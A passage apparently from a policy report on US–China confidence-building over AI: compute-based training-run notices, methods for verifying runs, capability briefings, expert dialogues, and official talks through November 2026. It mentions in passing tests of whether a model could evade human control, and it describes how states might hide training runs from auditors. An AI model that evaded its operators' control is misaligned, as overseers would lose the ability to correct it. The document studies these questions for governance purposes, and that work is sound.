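| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The US government chose its threshold of 10^26 operations a little over three years ago. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could now match the 2023 results of that much computation with less than half a per cent of it. Cutting the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would offset 15 to 25 months of progress, depending on the rate.

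Estimates of g are uncertain because they depend on knowing how much computation each model used. Researchers compare the growth in models' capabilities with the growth in training computation, as Epoch AI describes, and attribute any improvement that computation doesn't explain to better software. If outsiders have overestimated the computation used for recent models by more than for older ones, they have also overestimated its growth, and efficiency has improved faster than they think.

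A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will be able to afford training runs that only the leading developers once could. The technology investor David Sacks raised this objection in October against a bill Anthropic drafted, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He expects the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A rival government would have a similar complaint if it received hundreds of notices a month and could not tell which ones mattered.

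Two governments could avoid both errors by agreeing to announce their countries' ten largest runs each year, whatever their size. This rule would have no size threshold to update, but it would still miss a capable model trained with relatively little computation. Each government would also have to know about every large run on its territory to decide which ten to announce.

Training size still matters to some extent. Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, both of which are guesses, matching it would still take 10^26. backslashN was more pessimistic and called the news bad for most proposed agreements that depend on checking computation.

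### Capability that needs no large run

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks after it has learned to predict text in pretraining, can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149. Anthropic tested the models in different ways, so small differences may mean little.

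A notice that covered only pretraining would have missed those gains. Even a notice based on cumulative computation may miss them if the later stage uses little. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's skill using a fraction of the computation.

Users can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computation at the time of use, as the British tests of larger token budgets showed. A government could therefore get more out of an existing model by assigning more chips to it, with no training run to announce. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated in the data. One of Epoch AI's four measures,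 based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that tracks the model more closely than FLOP does. Pretraining loss is the average of

−log(q)

over a long text, where q is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

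Kaplan supports the search for shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but he considers loss a flawed basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed loss as one measure to track and quoted a METR employee who preferred it to raw computation because it reflects efficiency gains.

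A government could include the final loss in its completion message without setting any limit on loss. Two rivals would first have to measure loss on the same text, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not do. Including the figure would also bring the notice much closer to a capability disclosure. Pachocki acknowledged that the figure gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Developers could also report how they use all their chips, rather than reporting a single run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every task with its chip-hours and purpose, publish the totals and let an outsider audit them. In the paper's hypothetical example, research to improve capabilities takes about two-thirds of a company's computation. The proposal is meant to shrink that share, which would be a limit, but publishing the totals could serve as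 a confidence-building measure even without one. A sharp rise in the share would suggest that a developer was speeding up, whatever its mix of training and testing.

Such reports need a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot easily evade. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they exclude anything that uses little computation. Ignoring small-scale work makes the reports simpler, but a researcher with a good idea and a few chips could improve every later run without changing the reported totals.

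Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computation, and announces a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Chinese officials can read anything the company publishes.

### Checking an announced run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that declared uses of AI chips are as described from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The report, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, considers runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 chips takes about two months, which is near the low end of that range. If the threshold had to keep falling as training became more efficient, it would soon apply to runs that these methods were not designed to find.

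| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New data centres and their power and cooling equipment | Available, but only a supplement |
| Inspections and chip counts | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Could start at once if the host agreed |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | False notices and hidden runs | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
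| Power sensors | Whether a data centre's workload adds up to its records | Needs development |
| Network taps | Whether chips are doing only the declared work | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Recomputing samples | Whether an announced run took place as described | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Where chips are and what they have run | Some exist, but not secure enough against a state |

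Recomputation gives the best evidence about a particular run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model's parameters, along with the data it used between them.
2. It gives the rival a cryptographic commitment to these records, so that any later change would show.
3. After the run, the rival picks some of the intervals at random.
4. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals, starting from each saved snapshot, and reports whether it arrives at the next one.

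If a share f of the intervals is false, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is (1 − f)^n. If 5 per cent are false, 60 checks would miss them all about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips.

Chips may round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so the check has to tolerate small differences without letting a state use them to hide cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. The two governments would also have to agree on a building where both were willing to bring their training records, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

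Other methods are cruder but could catch some false notices. If a government announced a giant run to look stronger than it was, it would need enough chips to make the claim believable, and inspectors could count them. Power sensors could show whether the chips were busy, but they would be less reliable for identifying what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could disguise training as other work. Network taps would record the data passing between chips for comparison with the declared task.

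Inspectors would also see things that a developer wanted to hide. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a partial model for handling this. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. An inspector's report to a rival government could follow the same rule, so the reader would at least know which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. However, METR found it difficult to describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

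### Looking for an unannounced run

Analysts can estimate a new data centre's power supply from satellite images of the equipment outside. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 145 days would need about 28 megawatts. But a data centre that answers customers' questions can draw as much power as one that trains a model, and look the same in the images. A developer may also own far more chips than one run requires, so a large run can take place in a building that foreign analysts have watched for years.

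Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could count them at the factory and track them from there. Inspectors could then visit data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. In future, servers around the world might locate chips by timing their replies. If a reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the request, it must have come from within 150 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could send replies from somewhere else.

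An inventory would have to cover far more than the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta combined probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies and other businesses control much of the rest, and some of them could rent it to a developer.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to check how each chip-hour was used. At the speed and utilisation used above, one chip provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can account for 90 per cent of them, the rest could provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP in five months. With 200,000 chips, the same 10 per cent gap would allow a run of that size in about two weeks.

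Given these figures, any audit would have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen judge that their basic logging method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If a company could mislabel 6 per cent of the work of 200,000 chips without being caught, it could complete a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days. An audit with that error would catch a large shift in a company's priorities much more reliably than it would catch a single hidden run.

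A developer might also spread a run across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre could prove it was not taking part by agreeing to slow outside connections. For example, chips could be arranged in groups of 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to everything else. The chips could still exchange text with users but could not efficiently share the much larger updates that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A secure processor attached to each chip could check more, and they estimate one version would take less than two years to design and test.

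The people working on a secret training run may be the most likely to expose it. A large run involves many engineers, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. But a government can intimidate its staff or choose loyal ones, and a rival would struggle to protect a whistleblower in another country.

Most of these methods come from writers who want to enforce limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest example, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24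 FLOP and would have been illegal under the treaty.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such research would let developers build stronger models below the threshold. Two governments that only exchanged notices would not restrict that research, so they would have to keep revising their threshold as methods improved. But failing to detect a run would harm them less than it would under a ban. A state that obeyed a ban could fall behind one that cheated, whereas a state that only has to announce its runs can still train whatever it likes.

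That makes a modest notice worth considering even though nobody can fully check it. A notice based on the clause about computing clusters in Biden's order would be easier to check. Governments could tell each other when a new cluster of 100,000 chips or more was due to start work, and update the figure as the cluster grew. Such a cluster takes many months to build and needs a large supply of electricity, so a rival's satellites would probably detect the site anyway. The notice would reveal little about what the cluster was for, but it would explain construction that the other side could already see.

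## What governments and experts say could be disclosed in briefings

A rival that receives a reliable notice about a new computing cluster still wouldn't know what the models trained there can do. A government could explain this in a briefing, but there is no public record of rival governments regularly briefing each other on AI capabilities, so the evidence is mostly what officials and experts say they would accept. Many of them would share how they test AI systems, but few have proposed sharing the results, which would reduce a rival's uncertainty more.

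### The UNIDIR survey

In late May 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked diplomats at a closed workshop to score possible confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024) describes the results. The diplomats came from all the UN's regional groups, and the workshop's rules kept their countries secret. They scored ten measures, six of them in two versions, for a total of 16 options.

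Puscas distinguishes measures that states take from actions they agree to avoid, and transparency from cooperation. A state that publishes how its lawyers review new weapons is being transparent, and if it also trains other countries' reviewers, it is cooperating. By these definitions, a capability briefing would be a transparency measure, and a joint test would involve both transparency and cooperation.

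The diplomats scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning how politically acceptable and feasible it was, and on impact, meaning how much good they expected it to do. The table gives the average scores for half of the options.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing and evaluating AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
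| Promote unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

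A national strategy was the most acceptable option and one of the least demanding, because a state can write one without revealing anything it wants to hide. The UN expert group ranked last on both counts. Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating other talks and that small delegations lacked the staff for another forum.

None of the options involved describing what a state's AI can do. The closest was publishing good practice in testing, which scored well. The scores for legal reviews may be a better guide to how states would feel about a briefing. Diplomats rated the acceptability of publishing their own review procedures at 3.0 and of funding or training reviewers at 3.3, and Puscas infers that states may be more willing to build skills than to reveal how they work. If states hesitate to describe a legal procedure, they would probably hesitate more to disclose the abilities of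 a secret model.

Puscas calls the results illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Gaps of a tenth or two of a point mean little. The averages also give a country with no frontier models the same weight as one that has them, and don't show how China and the United States answered, if they took part.

Some diplomats worried that AI has no agreed definition. Others replied that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Rivals could likewise begin briefings before they agree on what counts as a capability.

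### What experts can let slip

Unofficial dialogues, or track II talks, bring together experts who do not speak for their governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, identifies two ways such talks could harm a country's security. Participants might spread know-how that helps a rival build more dangerous AI, or reveal how capable their country's AI is when their government wants to keep that secret. A government that briefs a rival chooses to reveal something, but its officials could still reveal more than they intended.

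The two dangers can arise separately. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful, so an expert who explains the technique spreads know-how without revealing how good any particular model is. An expert who mentions that a company has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons gives away no technical detail, but listeners may conclude that the models are close to providing such help. They may draw a similar conclusion if a company suddenly tightens its security or a delegation keeps raising cyberattacks.

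Guest and Williams recommend topics that do not depend on secret information. The table pairs some of them with riskier topics.

| Safer topic | Riskier topic |
|---|---|
| Lessons from audits, red teaming and risk assessments | Technical details of the models that a company tested |
| Which risks need international rules | Evidence of those risks from unreleased models |
| When researchers should withhold dangerous findings | How a developer protects its model weights |
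| Tests of whether a model could evade human control | Tests of whether a model could help make weapons |
| Detecting abnormal behaviour in AI systems | Safety techniques that also make models more useful |

In the fourth pair, instructions for eliciting weapons knowledge from a model would help anyone who wanted to use that knowledge, but a rival would find it harder to turn a model's skill at evading its own operators against another country. Even so, Guest and Williams concede that methods for testing how well a model acts on its own could help developers build better AI agents. This matters more in 2026, when developers use such agents heavily in their own research.

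These judgements rest on reasoning, not observation of actual dialogues, and they leave out the risk that spies will target participants. Guest and Williams also suggest that participants hold a debriefing after each dialogue to check whether they left with a distorted view of the other side. Governments could do the same after a capability briefing.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

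The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology. Several participants have written about what the US and Chinese governments might exchange.

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests ways to rank the risks of military AI, and three other members of the dialogue respond, including Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon. Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents describing the process, but "not code". He also suggests they announce exercises involving AI systems such as drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. But he warns that nobody can easily tell from outside whether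 a drone or satellite uses AI. The access needed to prove it could expose weaknesses and invite spying.

Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a similar but more tentative suggestion in the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi thinks China and the United States might one day share limited information about their testing practices and safety. Sun Chenghao, another contributor, expects nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to remain too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and prefers to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing the risks of civilian AI.

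In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, proposes a technical working group that would meet regularly to move the two countries towards common evaluation methods and common expectations for testing before release. Xiao does not propose that the group exchange test results on secret models. Any briefing would also face a practical obstacle, according to the article, because governments have the authority to negotiate but companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI.

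In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) count at least eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI since 2022. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and they recommend including more engineers and company staff. They also recommend that official talks focus on military AI, because the Trump administration does not want to burden American companies. That focus would leave out much of what a rival wants to know, since companies own the most capable models and the same model can have civilian and military uses.

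Camp and Bachman offer a centre at Sandia National Laboratories, where they work, as a neutral host. Chinese officials are unlikely to consider it neutral, because Sandia helps to design American nuclear weapons. However, the centre worked with Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s, and technical staff from rival weapons laboratories cooperated to measure nuclear tests in 1988.

The agreement between the American and Chinese proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kahl, Sun and Xiao take part in the same dialogue, and people who join such dialogues tend to favour talks. The Tsinghua centre does research for Chinese ministries, so its staff may have a good idea of what officials would tolerate, but their essays do not commit the government to anything.

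In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further, suggesting that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and give updates on their internal AI capabilities. This would prepare the ground for later inspections and help each country judge whether the other is close to building a catastrophically dangerous system.

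Barnett devotes only a paragraph to the idea and does not explain who would give the updates or how a rival would check them. Barnett also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so an update would need to include more than scores. The information is meant partly to help governments decide when to jointly restrain AI, so a government that opposes any such limit might refuse the briefing to avoid moving towards one.

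### From test methods to a live demonstration

Two governments could start with material that experts already seem willing to share and add more revealing material later. The table shows one possible order.

| Contents | Benefit to the rival | Main risk to the briefer |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods: the skills tested, tools, budgets and scoring | It can judge how seriously the other side tests, and interpret later scores | The methods may help the rival draw out dangerous skills, and the choice of tests may hint at what the briefer has found |
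| Score ranges for released models | It can correct large errors in its estimates | The rival learns what the models can do without their safeguards |
| Results on internal models | It learns about models it cannot test | The rival learns how large the briefer's lead is, or how small |
| A live demonstration on a task the rival chooses | It gets strong evidence of at least that much ability | The demonstration may look like a threat or expose a weakness |

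A briefing on released models would be more useful if it covered the models with their safeguards switched off, because repeating scores that the rival could measure for itself would be pointless. Reporting scores as ranges would hide some detail, but it could also mislead. If the ranges were 20 points wide, a model that improved from 62 to 78 per cent would stay in the same range, while one that improved from 79 to 81 would move up a range and seem to have improved sharply. Overlapping ranges would reduce this problem.

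Results on internal models would fill the largest gap in a rival's knowledge. A government could limit what it revealed by waiting, for example by describing each internal model six months after staff began using it. The information would be out of date, but the rival could still learn whether its past estimates had been too high or too low. The two sides would also have to keep revising the list of tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that AI may advance considerably while diplomats are still negotiating.

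A state cannot fake solving a difficult new problem in a live demonstration. But human experts could be secretly helping the model, so the rival would learn what the state can do and not necessarily what the model can do alone. A short time limit would make such help less likely. Breaking into a computer network in front of foreign officials would look like a threat, whereas finding and repairing flaws in software that both countries use would show a related skill and make both safer.

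Support drops quickly for items further down the table. Kahl, Qi and Xiao propose sharing test methods or practices, and only Barnett proposes updates on internal capabilities. None of the four proposes a live demonstration.

### Making a briefing believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince a rival that it will not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that fears this might attack first. They classify private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk". An aggressive government can give the same assurance as easily as a peaceful one. A capability briefing without evidence has the same weakness.

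A promise becomes more believable if breaking it is expensive. Let G be what a government would gain by using its AI against a rival, and C what it would lose by breaking its promise not to. The promise is credible if

C > G

even for the most aggressive government that the rival thinks it might be facing. Spending money in advance does not help, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word, and an aggressive government has at least as much reason to spend it. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but a country with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation. Patell and Guest see more promise in assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though G could be so large that even this would fail.

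A government that lies in a briefing risks the embarrassment of being caught. Companies eventually release some of their internal models, and a rival could then compare them with what it was told. The briefing government could make this check stricter by handing over a cryptographic commitment to the full test results and revealing the results a year later. The commitment would not expose results that were false from the start, and it would not help with models that companies never release.

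To feel completely safe, a rival would have to believe that the American systems it knows about could not or would not threaten its survival, and that the United States had no others. Patell and Guest consider both claims very hard to verify. They also argue that complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a rival may doubt that AI can give any country enough of an advantage to destroy another, that the United States is about to gain that advantage, or that it would use it that way.

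A small change in a rival's beliefs could lower its estimate of the danger. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then misuse it. The rival's estimate of the danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. A briefing that halved the second figure would halve the estimate. But an honest briefing from a country that was close to such an advantage would raise the estimate.

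Intentions can also change when a state gets a new government or becomes more powerful, so a single briefing would soon lose its value. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy could provide fresh evidence of what a government wants.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The announcement disclosed a result from internal models without a demonstration, so it shows how much a rival could learn from a briefing, although it was not itself a briefing to a rival.

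A Chinese analyst would have good reason to believe that the discovery was real. Two competing companies had reported the same kind of result. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). China might discount the word of an American ally, but it could also look at what American organisations were doing. Both companies had brought forward their move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same move. These actions are better evidence than Britain's statement alone because changing encryption across a large organisation is expensive.

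The analyst could also conclude that at least two American developers had internal models capable of advanced work in cryptography. Because both succeeded separately, other developers, including Chinese ones, might soon succeed too. Researchers who know a weakness exists will search longer than those who suspect there is nothing to find.

The announcement also narrowed Chinese cryptographers' search. The companies said that the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit (2026). The cryptographers could give these standards a lower priority and concentrate on other widely used algorithms.

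Much remained hidden, including how practical an attack would be and how much human experts had contributed. The companies and the British agency saw no immediate threat to the public, but a rival would want to know what American intelligence agencies could do with the discovery before everyone else changed their encryption. The order in which the companies shared the news would increase the rival's suspicion. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. Officials in Beijing might similarly see a discovery by two American companies as belonging to the US government.

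Five days earlier, Anthropic had been able to reveal far more when it published four papers of results on lattice cryptography, a type meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and computers had checked the proofs. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the main result did not break the US standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The December discovery concerned weaknesses in cryptography that people were still using, so publishing the proof might have helped attackers.

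The companies could in principle have proved more to a rival without explaining their methods. The rival might have set a puzzle using a weakened version of the algorithm, with a short key, for the companies to solve much faster than known methods allow. But the rival would have needed to know which algorithm to use, and that was one of the secrets. A cryptographic commitment to the full write-up would have revealed less. The companies could have published the commitment immediately and opened it after most users had changed their encryption, proving that they had written the document by December 2026.

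Timing would have been the hardest part of a real briefing. An early warning could have helped China protect its own banks and networks, and so shown that the United States did not mean to exploit the weakness. But it would also have pointed Chinese intelligence to weak points that American organisations had not yet fixed. Waiting for those fixes would have protected the United States but left China exposed, as a suspicious rival would expect.

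### Whether disclosure helps the side that is behind

Two countries can exchange the same kind of information but benefit very unequally. The follower learns from the leader's results which abilities are achievable and worth funding, while the leader may learn little in return. Guest and Williams add that a rival could work around a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly once it knew what the other side could not do. The United States also needs briefings less, because many of the best Chinese models are public.

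Patell and Guest answer a related objection, that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They reply that reassuring rivals is in the United States' own interest if it makes war less likely, and that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning. How strong this reply is depends on how likely a rival is to attack to stop American AI, and they acknowledge that experts disagree widely about that. If the chance is negligible, the United States gives up information and gets little in return.

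Secrecy can also hurt the leader, because a rival that overestimates the leader's AI may race to match capabilities the leader does not have. Guest and Williams expect rivals to overestimate more often than they underestimate, but they note that ChatGPT surprised many governments and that people in China seem to have realized after AlphaGo that they had underestimated AI. An honest briefing could prompt a rival that underestimates the leader to speed up.

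If the leader shares results but not methods, the follower learns what is possible but not how to do it. This still helps the follower, as the cryptography announcement showed, but it helps less if the follower can already buy the model or newer models have replaced it.

The two sides also need not exchange the same kind of information. A follower might offer the locations of data centres or its procedures for testing military AI in return for results on the leader's models. This trade could be fair even if the leader's models were much better, as long as the leader could not easily get the follower's information itself.

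The objection is strongest against sharing methods that would help a rival use dangerous capabilities, and weakest against sharing general testing practices or results from old models. Before disclosing anything about its current internal models, the leading state would need to know whether its rival overestimated its lead, and its own intelligence agencies might not be able to tell.

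## Official talks between the United States and China from 2024 to November 2026

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had promised to tell the other what its models can do or to give notice of a training run. American officials also expect the two countries to compare how they test models before release. Most experts in the unofficial dialogues would support little beyond that. Each government's published statement covers the agreement on the channel in one sentence, so most other details come from officials' speeches and press reports.

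### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China Daily reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Camp and Bachman judged a year later that the results had been modest.

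Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the meeting partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage the risks of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. But the Geopolitechs article lists China's science and industry ministries among the supporting agencies, so the Chinese side may have had more technical knowledge than this suggests.

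In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is a promise about how each country will use AI, but it gives neither any information about the other's models, and neither can see from outside whether the other is keeping the promise.

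The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president in January 2025. One person who urged the incoming Trump team to keep them going recalled that the team did not seem particularly interested (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

### The Beijing summit

In April 2026, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed officials in both countries. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda, arguing that Chinese models would probably soon match the hacking skills of American ones and that criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere. It also noted that some former American officials doubted such talks were worthwhile.

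The presidents discussed AI in Beijing but signed no framework for governing it. Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had talked about "standard guardrails" and possibly working together on them, according to The Next Web. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in a statement on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. This confirmed what US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already said, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

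Four months passed before the talks. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to define basic terms, such as "frontier model". *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side, which national security officials and diplomats had led in 2024. Bessent had a particular reason to take an interest, having warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

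### Two versions of the September agreement

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who oversees economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Afterwards he said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He also called for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the officials had kept chip export controls out of the talks and that China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

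Xi arrived at the White House later that week. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump resisted new curbs. Late on 25 September the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results of the visit, and China's State Council, or cabinet, followed with its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

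| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

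The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The most obvious difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the State Council did not use it. Four days later Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order.

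Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese duty officer who understood "SI incident" in that sense might expect a warning only about something extraordinary. The White House uses the term for the same incidents that the Chinese text covers, so the difference in wording should be harmless if the people running the channel know this.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not said which communication line an officer should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

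Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A week after the summit, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as a proposal. This may be because the details were unsettled, or only because Bessent had recorded the interview earlier.

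### Bessent's November speech

On 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to go further and "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

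This would be an exchange of methods and need not reveal any model's score. It would help Chinese analysts interpret the scores that American companies publish, but they would learn less about internal models, which companies may never put through their pre-release tests.

Bessent also said that either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released.

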